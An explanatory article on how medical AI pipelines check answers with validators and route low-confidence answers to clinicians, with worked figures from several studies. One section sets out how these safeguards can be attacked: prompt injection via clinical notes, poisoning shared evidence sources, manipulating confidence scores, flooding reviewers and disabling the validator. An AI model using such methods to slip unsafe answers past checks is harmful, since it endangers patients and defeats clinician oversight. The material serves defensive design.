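# Automated answer checking and uncertainty-triggered clinician review in medical AI: how the safeguards work, what they cost and how they can be attacked

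## What validators and review thresholds do in a medical AI pipeline

A medical AI pipeline is a chain of programs that takes in a question about someone's care and returns an answer, a summary or a recommendation. Its main component is a large language model. Developers train the model on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by repeating that prediction. The resulting text reads fluently whether or not it is true. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or if no reliable source supports it. In medicine, a single wrong dose or drug class can change a patient's outcome.

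Many designs therefore place two safeguards between the model that writes the answer (the generator) and the person who reads it. One is a validator, a second model or program that checks the answer against evidence before release. The other is a review threshold. The system gives every answer a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right, and sends any answer below the threshold to a clinician.

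### One question, from retrieval to release

Suppose a woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, asks an online health service whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The service should warn her against it, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

In the classic arrangement, the pipeline first searches its evidence source, which is the set of guidelines, trial database, drug reference or patient record it checks answers against. Here the search finds the drug reference's entry on apixaban and anti-inflammatory painkillers, and the program adds that passage to the generator's input alongside the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model write from current documents instead of relying on what it learned in training. The search can be simple. The research system described in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Medical AI*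 (Nourmohammadi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) sends the user's question unchanged to PubMed, the US index of medical papers, and retrieves at most three articles.

The generator then writes a draft. Suppose the draft contains two claims: that ibuprofen is safe with apixaban at ordinary doses, and that the woman should take it with food.

The validator then checks the answer, usually claim by claim, since one sentence can be right and the next one wrong. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system called CHECK does this. A language model acting as judge tests whether the database implies each statement and, separately, whether it implies the opposite. If the database implies only the statement, the statement counts as fact. If it implies only the opposite, the statement counts as a hallucination, as the claim that ibuprofen is safe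 would. If it implies both, the database may be inconsistent with itself. If it implies neither, the judge records a coverage gap, as it would for the advice about food if the drug reference had nothing on the subject.

Pipelines differ in how they handle a claim that fails a check. The guideline chatbot in *ClinicBot* (2026) rejects any claim that lacks a citation to a specific recommendation or table row. Abridge, whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded visits, corrects the draft instead. In an example from Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro, but the draft note records Prozac. A detection model compares the claim with the transcript and marks it as unsupported, and a second system changes the drug to Lexapro. The second system can also delete a claim or clear the flag as a false alarm. This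 is the company's account of its own product, and Abridge still has the treating clinician review every note.

False alarms, meaning flags on sound content, are common. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked by hand all 606 claims that their validator had marked as refuted. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the flagged claims were true hallucinations, depending on the retrieval setup. Of the rest, 235 were validator mistakes, and 87 came from a conflict with another source or another edition of the guideline. The validator was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model since superseded, so the exact share is weak evidence about current systems, but it is still a mistake to count every flag as an error caught.

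Masimov and colleagues also run their pipeline in a different order. The generator first answers without retrieved evidence, and a program splits the answer into claims. The system then retrieves evidence, with five passages for each claim about a guideline, checks the claims and rewrites those it classifies as refuted. They chose this order so that they could study hallucinations that occur naturally. It also leaves a clear record of which passage led to which correction.

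Next comes the confidence score. One of the measures that Nourmohammadi and colleagues use is perplexity, which captures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $p_1$ is the probability that the model gave to the first word, $p_2$ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave each word, on (geometric) average, a one-in-ten chance. Low perplexity stands for high confidence, so the rule runs upside down: the example cut-off in the paper flags answers whose perplexity is above 10. There is a catch, which is that a separate small model computes the figure. It therefore reflects how predictable the wording is to that model, and not how sure the generator was. In this system a doubtful answer first gets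 more evidence and a rewrite, and goes to a human expert if the doubt persists. (A reader who looks up the paper should know that its "Clinical Reasoning Validator" is, despite the name, the part that writes the answer.)

iatroX, a clinical reference service used in the UK, instead bases its score on how closely the retrieved passages match the question, according to *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value* (2025). If the score stays too low after a wider search, the service declines to answer without generating any text or sending the question to a clinician.

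An answer that passes the checks goes to the user without clinician review, while a flagged answer waits in a queue for a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases that the system releases without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the score helps predict errors. In the woman's case, the validator found a contradiction, so a clinician sees the draft, ideally beside the passage that contradicts it, and replaces the advice before it reaches her.

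### Support and certainty

The two safeguards measure different things. The validator checks whether the evidence supports an answer, while the review threshold triggers clinician review when the system's confidence is too low. A model's confidence can be very high for a false answer and low for one that every guideline confirms.

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues explain the difference by sorting hallucinations by cause. In confusion, the model lacks the information but answers anyway, spreading its probability thinly over many possible words. An uncertainty score is well placed to detect this. In contamination, the model has learned a falsehood or an outdated rule from its training data as thoroughly as it learned correct information. The answer looks as steady as a correct one, so a score based on probabilities tends to miss it, and a database or an expert is needed to identify the error.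 Confabulation falls between the two: the model gives high probability to a plausible invention. Simple uncertainty measures often miss this too. CHECK tries to detect it by rewording the question and comparing several models, on the theory that an invented answer will vary across wordings and models while a true one will not.

The evidence check cannot assess answers that its evidence source does not cover. When Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model since superseded, about clinical trials and gave it only each trial's title, the judge could neither support nor contradict 29% of the answers. With well-prepared summaries of the trials in the model's input, that share fell to 2%. When the evidence source does not cover an answer, the system has only the uncertainty score to rely on.

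CHECK runs both tests in parallel and sends disagreements to a human. If the database contradicts an answer that the uncertainty classifier accepts, the system flags possible contamination. If the database supports an answer that the classifier rejects, the system flags a possible reasoning error. Questions that the database doesn't cover also go to a human. An answer that passes both tests is treated as correct, so errors that both tests miss go undetected. This can happen when the generator and validator make the same mistake. In the trial experiment, the same Llama model wrote and judged the answers, although it had the database to consult when judging.

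Some designs merge the two safeguards. The validator in *MedVAL* (2025) assigns each text one of four risk levels. The lowest means the text is safe without further review, and the highest means it should be discarded, regenerated or escalated to an expert. The risk level alone determines who reviews the text, without a separate measure of certainty.

### What each safeguard exposes to attack

Each safeguard adds an input, a decision and a dependency, any of which an attacker can target. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls: the training data, the queries, the outside documents a model reads while running, or the model itself. A validator gives attackers more opportunities to gain several of these kinds of control, because it is another model and often reads another set of documents.

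A validator reads the draft and the evidence, and someone else may have influenced the text of either. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text or image content as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers may never remove the risk completely, because a language model predicts the next token from everything in front of it and keeps no firm boundary between data and instructions. The post gives the example of a recruiter's model that scores job applications and receives a CV containing hidden instructions. A validator faces much the same risk because it also reads a document and returns a verdict on it. In a hospital, the hostile text could arrive in an imported clinical note, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity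 of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*.

Poisoning works more slowly. Goh and colleagues use the term for malicious material planted in a model's training data, but an attacker can also plant it in an evidence source. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026), a study of planted medical falsehoods, treats the evidence channel as the primary attack surface. If the generator and the validator consult the same drug reference, one false entry about apixaban could mislead both, and the validator would then confirm the generator's wrong draft.

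A human reviews an answer if its score falls below the threshold. Someone who can raise scores can therefore get bad answers released, while someone who can lower them can cause flooding, which means so many flags that reviewers fall behind or review carelessly. Goh and colleagues describe a related attack in which excessive requests use up computing capacity and degrade the service for other users. Flooding uses up clinicians' time in the same way, and that time is harder to expand than computing capacity.

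Designers also have to decide what a pipeline does when a component it depends on fails, and an attacker will look up what they decided. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) presents CLEAR-Med, a system that answers questions by querying a clinical database and has a model from a different provider validate the result. If that validator is unavailable or returns a malformed reply, CLEAR-Med gives no answer. This is cautious, but it lets anyone who can disable the validator stop the service from answering. In the system of Nourmohammadi and colleagues, the generator still answers when the PubMed search fails, but without the retrieved evidence.

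### How common such designs are

Published research describes very few systems in routine use. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 49 studies in which one language model judges another's output and found one production deployment. The true number is probably higher, though it is hard to say by how much, because a count of papers misses commercial products that nobody has written up.

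The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for routine medicines, with a version of both safeguards. The system must refer a case to a physician when the case's complexity exceeds preset safety thresholds or when the information conflicts. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told The Salt Lake Tribune, according to Healthesystems, that if the AI is uncertain, the patient goes to a Utah-licensed physician. A language model also reviews all patient interactions, which the agreement lists under quality assurance and safety monitoring. This is a looser role than that of a validator, which rules on an answer before release.

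The agreement reduces physician review in stages. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The last stage resembles a random audit, in which clinicians review a random sample of passed answers whatever their score. Neither safeguard can replace such an audit, because both show clinicians only the cases that already looked doubtful. In spring 2026, KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reported that the programme was still in its first stage, with a physician reviewing each decision. Patients therefore did not yet depend on the automatic safeguards alone.

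### An invented service

Organizations that use medical AI publish too little data to show how errors, false alarms and staff time interact, so the example here uses a hypothetical service with invented figures.

- The service sends 10,000 answers a day.
- Of these, 400 contain an error that matters, meaning one that could affect a patient's care.
- The validator flags 80% of the faulty answers.
- It also flags 10% of the sound ones.
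- A clinician takes 4 minutes to review a flagged answer.
- The reviewing clinician catches 70% of the errors seen.

In the basic version, every flagged answer goes to a clinician and every other answer is released without review. The 10% is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that the validator wrongly flags. Masimov and colleagues instead measured the share of flags that were justified. A validator with a low false-alarm rate can still score poorly on this measure, because sound answers far outnumber faulty ones.

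## Building a validator that checks answers against evidence

The validator in the invented service flags an assumed 80% of faulty answers. The share a real validator flags depends on choices its builder makes at five steps.

1. Split the answer into claims, each short enough for a reader to call it true or false.
2. Search the evidence source for each claim separately, because a passage that settles one claim may have no bearing on the next.
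3. Ask two questions about each claim: does the evidence imply it, and does the evidence imply its opposite?
4. Combine the verdicts on the claims into one verdict on the answer.
5. Release the answer, rewrite it or flag it for a clinician. A rewritten answer is a new answer, so it goes back to step 1.

An example in *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) shows why the two questions in step 3 are separate. A massage therapist asks how long recovery takes after surgery to remove cysts from both wrists, and a chatbot replies that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off demanding physical work. The checking program retrieves medical passages, including one about military personnel who had the same operation, and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. The model returns "false" on the grounds that the passage gives no general recommendation about time off work.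 The passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim, but a validator that can only return "true" or "false" has no way to record that. A contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim without evidence needs a wider search or a clinician's review.

Averaging support across claims in step 4 can hide the one error that could hurt the patient. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives the example of a clinical tool that reports 95% support for a drug recommendation. One of its claims is that the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, falls within the range allowed for the drug, but the official drug label the tool retrieved contradicts this. It is safer to hold the answer when the total weight of its contradicted claims exceeds a set limit, with a high weight for a dose or a contraindication and a low one for advice about taking a tablet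 with food.

### How splitting goes wrong

Claim splitting became popular through a program called FActScore, which researchers tested mostly on biographies. Biographies consist largely of sentences such as "Michael Collins was a pilot", which are easy to separate into claims. Medical advice is harder to split because it is full of conditions and often refers back to something said earlier.

One answer in the collection that Huang and colleagues studied told a patient that if certain tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist who knew them better. FActScore's method, with GPT-4o-mini doing the splitting, turned this into three claims:

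- The tests are rare.
- The tests are uncommon.
- They may recommend that you see a specialist.

None of these claims is in the answer. The first two state a condition as a fact, and they repeat each other. The third drops the condition and doesn't make clear what "they" refers to. No guideline can settle whether some unnamed tests are rare, so the validator either finds nothing or finds a passage about some other test. In treatment advice, dropping a condition can reverse the verdict. If an answer tells people to avoid ibuprofen when they take a blood thinner, and the splitter drops the condition, the validator will search for evidence that everyone should avoid ibuprofen. It will find evidence against that and flag a correct answer.

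Huang and colleagues designed MedScore to avoid these faults. Its prompt describes each type of bad claim, gives eight worked examples and includes the surrounding text, so that the model can replace "they" with a name and keep any conditions attached to a claim. It also excludes statements such as "I spoke to your doctor", which no outside source could confirm. Two annotators reviewed the claims from three chatbot answers and accepted 14 of FActScore's 75 and 28 of MedScore's 39. A third splitter, VeriScore, had the highest share accepted, with 9 out of 10.

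VeriScore reached its high share by extracting very few claims. It found none in 44 of 300 answers, although every answer was rewritten from a real doctor's advice. In a second collection, written by ordinary users of Yahoo! Answers, it found none in 54% of answers. One of these mentioned starvation and laxatives as ways to lose weight fast, while advising against them. An answer with no extracted claims cannot fail a check, so a validator should flag it. Three annotated answers are a small sample, but the counts over hundreds of answers fit the same pattern, with FActScore producing about 29 claims per answer, MedScore 14 and VeriScore 4.

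The choice of evidence changes the result as much as the splitting does. When the program checked MedScore's claims from the same 300 answers against retrieved medical literature, 63% were judged true. The share was 70% when GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge, 95% when a smaller medical model did the same, and 93% when the claims were checked against the doctors' original replies. The problem is not specific to these models, which are now old. A validator's percentage of true claims means little unless its builder also names the evidence source. The search can also return irrelevant text. Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from their collection because it sometimes returned the plots of medical films and television programmes.

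Even if a validator splits an answer into claims perfectly, checking each claim separately can miss contradictions between them. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model since superseded, to advise a woman who takes isotretinoin for acne and thinks she may be pregnant. Isotretinoin can seriously harm a fetus. Early in its answer, the model advised stopping the drug after a positive pregnancy test, but in its conclusion it advised stopping immediately. GPT-4o then checked the answer, found 13 claims and rated them all true. Three pharmacists found 16 claims and rated three of them only "mostly true". They wanted the woman to stop immediately, and they thought the answer understated the importance of folic acid. When asked separately to find contradictions, GPT-4o missed the conflict about when to stop and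 instead suggested improvements, such as mental health support.

The same model agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 isolated statements about medicines that Ryan and colleagues gave it. That is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that single facts are easier to check. A builder can add a check for conflicts across the whole answer, though the one tested missed a conflict that a pharmacist would notice. Omissions are harder still, because a claim-by-claim check examines only what the answer contains. An answer might correctly describe the risk of taking ibuprofen with apixaban but leave out the signs of bleeding that call for urgent help, and every claim in it would still pass.

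### CHECK's two questions and its second opinion

CHECK, the system of Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, puts the two questions of step 3 at the centre of its design. Its judge can work on whole paragraphs, sentences or single claims. It may call a statement supported only if it can deduce the statement from explicit statements in the database, and contradicted only if it can deduce the negation. Each of the four possible labels carries a score:

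| Does the database imply the statement? | Does it imply the opposite? | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fact | 1 |
| No | Yes | Hallucination | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Judgment error | 0.5 |
| No | No | Coverage gap | 0.5 |

A judgment error requires rechecking the database and the judge's reading of it, while a coverage gap requires more evidence. Both get the same score, so a pipeline that stores only the score can't distinguish them.

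A second program examines the same answer without the database. It feeds the finished text through five language models and records, at each token, the probabilities that each model gave to the possible next tokens. From these it computes two main kinds of measure. The first is entropy, which shows how widely one model spread its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible token. If the model gave all its probability to one token, the entropy is 0. If it found four tokens equally likely, the entropy is 2. The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two models:

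$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the probabilities that the two models assigned to the same token. The divergence is 0 when the models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart. The program reduces all these numbers to summary statistics, such as their average and spread over the answer, and a trained classifier uses those statistics to estimate the probability that the answer is a hallucination.

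The database judge labelled the classifier's training examples, with no labelling by hand, so the classifier can learn the judge's mistakes. Most of the examples of facts also came from answers that the generator wrote using a good summary of the trial, while many of the hallucinations came from answers it wrote from the trial's title alone. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise answers written with little information, whether or not they are false.

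The classifier was right on 91% of 454 held-out answers about trials, but labelling every answer a fact would have been right on 82%. It caught 66% of the 82 hallucinations and missed about 28. It also did worse on single claims than on paragraphs. On a separate set of texts about diseases, it scored a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random fact 96% of the time for paragraphs and 76% of the time for single claims, where guessing would give 50%. Splitting answers into single claims helps the evidence check locate an error, but it gives a probability-based classifier less text to work with.

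The full rules for combining the two results, including the disagreements already mentioned, are:

| Evidence check | Classifier | What CHECK does |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | Confirms the answer as accurate |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Marks it as a hallucination; the generator can then rewrite it with verified facts |
| Hallucination | Fact | Sends it to a human as possible contamination |
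| Fact | Hallucination | Sends it to a human as a possible error of reasoning |
| Coverage gap | Either | Takes the classifier's label for now and asks a human to confirm it |

CHECK's published rules don't cover judgment errors, so anyone who builds on it has to add a rule for them. The cautious choice would be to send these cases to a human, who should be able to correct the database as well as the answer.

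For the coverage gaps, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues asked human reviewers to look at the 10 answers that the classifier rated most likely to be hallucinations and the 10 it rated least likely. The reviewers disagreed with the classifier once. This tests only the extremes, where classification is easiest. The review also found that many of the low-risk answers were true and had support in the database, but the judge had marked that support as missing because the wording differed.

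### What the trial benchmark measured

The best-known result for CHECK comes from 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials, on topics such as the trial's purpose, who could enrol, the main outcome and side effects. Llama 3.3 70B answered all 1,500 questions under three conditions, and the database judge labelled the answers.

| What the generator received | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgment error |
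|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's title | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| The full registry record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| A prepared summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, CHECK reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. The fall is real, but it happened because the generator received better information, not because a validator caught or removed errors. A person who has read only a trial's title will also invent details if pressed, and will do much better with a summary. The result is good evidence for careful retrieval, but it doesn't measure how many errors the validator would catch in a working service.

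Even as a measure of accuracy, the 0.3% (four or five answers) should be interpreted cautiously. Llama was judging its own answers, as noted earlier, and Llama models had also written the summaries from the registry's records. In the last condition, the generator worked from the same summaries that made up the judge's database, so if a summary misreported a trial, an answer that repeated the mistake would count as a fact. Correlated mistakes of this kind can make any validator look better than it is. The comparison may also have penalized the full registry record unfairly, because the record contains true details that the summaries leave out. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues think that such details explain many of its coverage gaps. Human reviewers checked samples of the summaries and of the judge's verdicts, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

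The paper's supplement includes a model-written conclusion about a trial of antineoplaston therapy in children with a type of brain tumour. The trial had 11 patients and no comparison group, but the model described it as successfully demonstrating the treatment's efficacy and safety, which a trial of that size and design cannot do. If such a conclusion entered the database, the judge would find support for the claim that the treatment works, even if it followed its instructions correctly.

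A trial database has other limits. It records what a trial reported, which a later trial may have overturned. CHECK's copy of the registry dated from November 2024, so it would lack newer results until someone updated it. It also holds no information about the person asking. The judge could confirm that a drug worked in a trial but miss that this patient's kidney disease would have excluded her from it.

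### MedVAL checks a text against its own input

CHECK needs a database that somebody has to build and maintain. Other methods need a correct reference answer written by an expert. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, which needs neither. Its validator compares the generator's text with the input it came from, such as a summary with the full radiology report or a Spanish translation with the English original, and looks for differences in meaning.

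Training a validator usually takes thousands of texts that doctors have graded. MedVAL replaces the doctors' grades with planted errors. For each input, GPT-4o writes one clean text and one damaged text. A random setting decides how serious the damage should be: none (0), slight (0.33), moderate (0.67) or severe (1). Slight damage should be unlikely to affect a clinical decision, while severe damage could lead to an unsafe one. GPT-4o then grades both texts on the same scale, and a formula measures how well the grades fit the plan:

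$$M = 1 - \frac{c^2 + (d-\delta)^2 + (d-c-\delta)^2}{6}$$

Here $\delta$ is the damage requested, $c$ is the grade for the clean text and $d$ is the grade for the damaged one. Ideally $c$ is 0 and $d$ equals $\delta$, which makes $M$ equal to 1. The 6 is the largest value the numerator can reach.

MedVAL keeps a pair of texts only if $M$ is at least 0.9. If the setting was 0.67, and GPT-4o graded the clean text 0 and the damaged text 0.33, $M$ is about 0.96 and the pair is kept, so a disagreement of one level can pass the filter. If the setting was 1 and the grade was 0.33, $M$ falls to 0.85 and the pair is removed. This filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples, and models trained on those did better than models trained on all 2,000. However, because GPT-4o both planted the errors and graded them, the filter tends to remove serious errors that GPT-4o cannot recognise, so the new validator gets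 little training on them.

For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 texts from six tasks. The two lower risk levels counted as safe and the two higher ones as unsafe. Aali and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the validator flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

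Training raised the average F1 across five models from 66.2% to 82.8%. Most of the gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, which went from 15.3% to 80.9%. The average of the other four rose from 78.9% to 83.3%.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Unsafe texts caught, before | Unsafe texts caught, after | Safe texts passed, before | Safe texts passed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.3% | 80.9% | 8.6% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
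| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 80.4% | 67.0% | 78.8% | 65.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.0% | 82.3% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 64.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 80.9% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 84.8% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 86.1% | 90.6% |

The last four columns matter more to a builder than F1 does. Before training, the smallest model labelled almost everything safe. Afterwards, it caught 92% of the unsafe texts but raised a false alarm on 44% of the safe ones. GPT-4o changed in the opposite direction, raising fewer false alarms but missing more unsafe texts. The method therefore works well for making a small, cheap validator usable, which helps a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers. It offers little to anyone who can already use a strong model. All five models have since been superseded. More than half of the test texts were also unsafe, a far higher share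 than a working service should produce.

MedVAL can catch some omissions because it compares the text with the whole input. Missing claims made up 14% of the errors that the physicians found. But MedVAL can't catch errors in the input itself. If a patient's record still lists a drug she stopped taking last year, a summary that repeats it is faithful to the record, and MedVAL should pass it.

The validator has less evidence to work with when a patient asks about a medicine, because the input is a short question without the facts needed to judge the reply. It has to rely on what it learned in training. After training, GPT-4o still did better on these questions than on any of the other five tasks, which suggests that a model's own knowledge covers much of what is needed for common medicines. But that knowledge is limited to the training data, so the validator can't check an answer against a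 guideline that changed last month unless the builder adds the guideline to the input.

### Required quotations

The checks described so far rely on a language model to read the evidence. An ordinary program can do part of this checking, and it gives the same result every time. In the simplest version, the generator must quote the exact words that support its answer, and the program searches the source for them.

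Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tried this on the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. Three models had to decide whether each trial admitted patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither, and they could decline to decide. The program accepted a quotation only if it appeared word for word in the abstract, ignoring differences in spacing. A second model then saw only the decision and the quotation, and judged whether the quotation supported the decision.

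| Model | Runs with a quotation | Runs with an exact quotation | Decisions that the judges found supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.3% | 83.3% | 73.8–78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8% | 91.2% | 48.0–59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.5% | 91.2% | 67.2–73.5% |

The results are given as ranges because each of the three models took a turn as judge. Invented quotations were rare, at 1 to 3 percentage points. The more common fault was a real quotation that did not establish the point. Gemini 3 Flash made the most accurate decisions of the three but gave the weakest quotations, so an answer that fails the quotation check is often correct. Keeping only the supported decisions raised accuracy, most clearly for Claude Opus 4.5, but left fewer decisions. The quotation requirement alone had already reduced the share of usable decisions by 1.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced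 all three.

A quotation also doesn't show what the rest of the source says. When a second annotator went from the abstracts to the full papers, the labels for seven trials changed from "metastatic" to "both", because only the full papers mentioned patients with localised disease. A model could quote an abstract exactly, pass the judge's check and still be wrong. The same can happen when it quotes an outdated guideline.

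R-GCRED (Saidi and Almulla, 2026), a research system that estimates the risk of depression from interviews and social media posts, uses a stricter version. It accepts a piece of evidence only if it meets four conditions. The symptom must be one of the candidates that the search returned for that passage, the output must use the permitted format, the quotation must be traceable to the person's own words, and the meaning of those words must support the claim. The system never counts the definition of a symptom as evidence that a person has it. Other medical validators need the same rule. A drug reference can establish that apixaban and ibuprofen are dangerous together, but evidence that a patient takes apixaban must come from her or her record.

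### Knowledge graphs and drug databases

A knowledge graph stores medicine as a network of concepts joined by named relations, such as "ibuprofen" joined to "bleeding" by "raises the risk of". A screen based on a knowledge graph converts a sentence to the same form and looks for a match. Alber and colleagues built such a screen in 2025 to catch harmful output from models trained on poisoned data. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the work took place, the screen runs in near-real time on ordinary computers and works with any language model because it examines only the output.

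*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 81.3%, a recall of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7% for this screen. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 86.3%, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Either way, the screen missed about 8% of the harmful content, and nearly one flag in five was false. The share of false flags would be higher in a service where harmful answers are rarer than in the test.

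Because the graph is separate from the generator's training data, a falsehood planted in that data does not automatically affect the screen. But the graph contains only the relations that someone has entered, so it may lack a new drug or still include a withdrawn recommendation. A simple relation such as "drug A treats disease B" leaves out the dose, the patient's age and exceptions such as kidney failure. A screen that looks up the relations in an answer also would not normally detect one that the answer should have mentioned.

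Hospitals already have more specialised databases for drug interactions. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison by Bischof and colleagues, who gave real patients' medication lists to GPT-4 and to three established interaction checkers. The standard method, based on the checkers, identified 280 clinically relevant interactions, while GPT-4 found 80. GPT-4 is an old model, and the checkers helped to define the right answer, so the gap is weak evidence about today's models. It still makes sense to look up the woman's apixaban in one of these databases. The lookup will fail if her medication list omits a drug, as it easily could with a painkiller she bought without a prescription.

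Format checks are narrower still. A program can test whether a medication record has all the fields that the hospital's software requires, but a record with the wrong dose in the right field will pass. Artsi and colleagues cite FHIR-GPT, a system that turns free text into medication records. Almost all its records passed the format check at the first attempt, while a little over 90% matched the correct record exactly.

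### Machine-checkable certificates

The most formal approach attaches a mathematical proof to each answer. Koomullil uses Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of the proof. Language models first split the answer into claims and judge how far the evidence supports and contradicts each one. The proof then establishes a statement about those judgments, for instance that the contradicted claims together carry less weight than the permitted limit. If they carry more, the system blocks the answer.

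Such a proof guarantees that, in the last part of the process, the program added the weights correctly and applied its release rule. An auditor can confirm this later without rerunning the language models. The proof does not show that the medical advice is right. If the model misread a drug label and recorded "supported", the proof is still valid even though the answer is wrong. Koomullil lists the model's judgments as named assumptions. He also explicitly excludes any falsehood that the model repeats consistently and that a corrupted evidence source confirms.

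In a test on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the method caught every contradiction Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the sound answers. A simpler check, based on how similar the answer was to the evidence, had to block at least 26.6% of the sound answers to catch every contradiction. The result is promising for planted contradictions in encyclopedia text, but nobody has yet repeated it on clinical text, where a contradiction may depend on a lab value, a date or an unstated condition.

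Koomullil also proposes an alternative to blocking the whole answer, in which the system releases the set of claims with the greatest total weight that it can certify and logs the ones it dropped. This needs care in medical advice because claims can depend on each other. Suppose an answer tells the woman that ibuprofen relieves knee pain and that people on apixaban should avoid it. If the validator wrongly marked the warning as contradicted, the system could drop it and release the first claim alone, with a valid certificate.

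## Estimating what the validator will miss

In the hypothetical service, the validator flags 320 of the day's 400 faulty answers and 960 of the 9,600 correct ones. Clinicians receive 1,280 flagged answers, of which only 25% contain an error. The other 80 faulty answers are released among the 8,720 that pass, so the selective risk is about 0.9%.

That 25% will fall if the service buys a better generator, because fewer answers will contain an error while the validator will still wrongly flag about a tenth of the correct ones.

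| Faulty answers a day | Share the validator flags | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Real errors among flags | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 320 | 960 | 25% | 80 |
| 200 | 80% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 40 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 990 | 7% | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 990 | 2% | 80 |

The last row assumes that the validator catches a smaller share of a better generator's errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Variation in Verification*, where they had 15 models check one another's work. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips. Strong models more often make one mistake early and reason consistently from it, so the result looks like a correct solution. The same proportional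 drop would cut the share of errors the invented validator catches from 80% to 20%. The service would then release 80 errors a day, as many as it did with a generator that made four times as many mistakes.

The drop could well be smaller in a medical service. The validators in this experiment had no evidence source, the models are now old, and Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the model that checked it. The validators also wrongly rejected fewer correct answers from strong generators, so false alarms would probably fall. Still, the drop appeared with nearly all the validators and in all three subject areas. A catch rate measured on last year's generator, or on planted errors, is therefore a poor guide to what the validator catches now.

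### Errors that generator and validator share

Shared errors, which generator and validator both make, are easiest to calculate for a validator that answers the question itself and passes the generator's answer if the two match. It misses an error only if it also gets the question wrong and gives the same wrong answer:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{validator wrong} \mid \text{generator wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

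Suppose the validator gets 15% of questions wrong, each question has three wrong options, and its mistakes are independent of the generator's. It then misses 0.15 × 1/3, or 5%, of the generator's errors. Now suppose the validator fails on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and the two choose the same wrong option in 60% of those shared failures. It then misses 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the generator's errors, although its overall accuracy may be the same.

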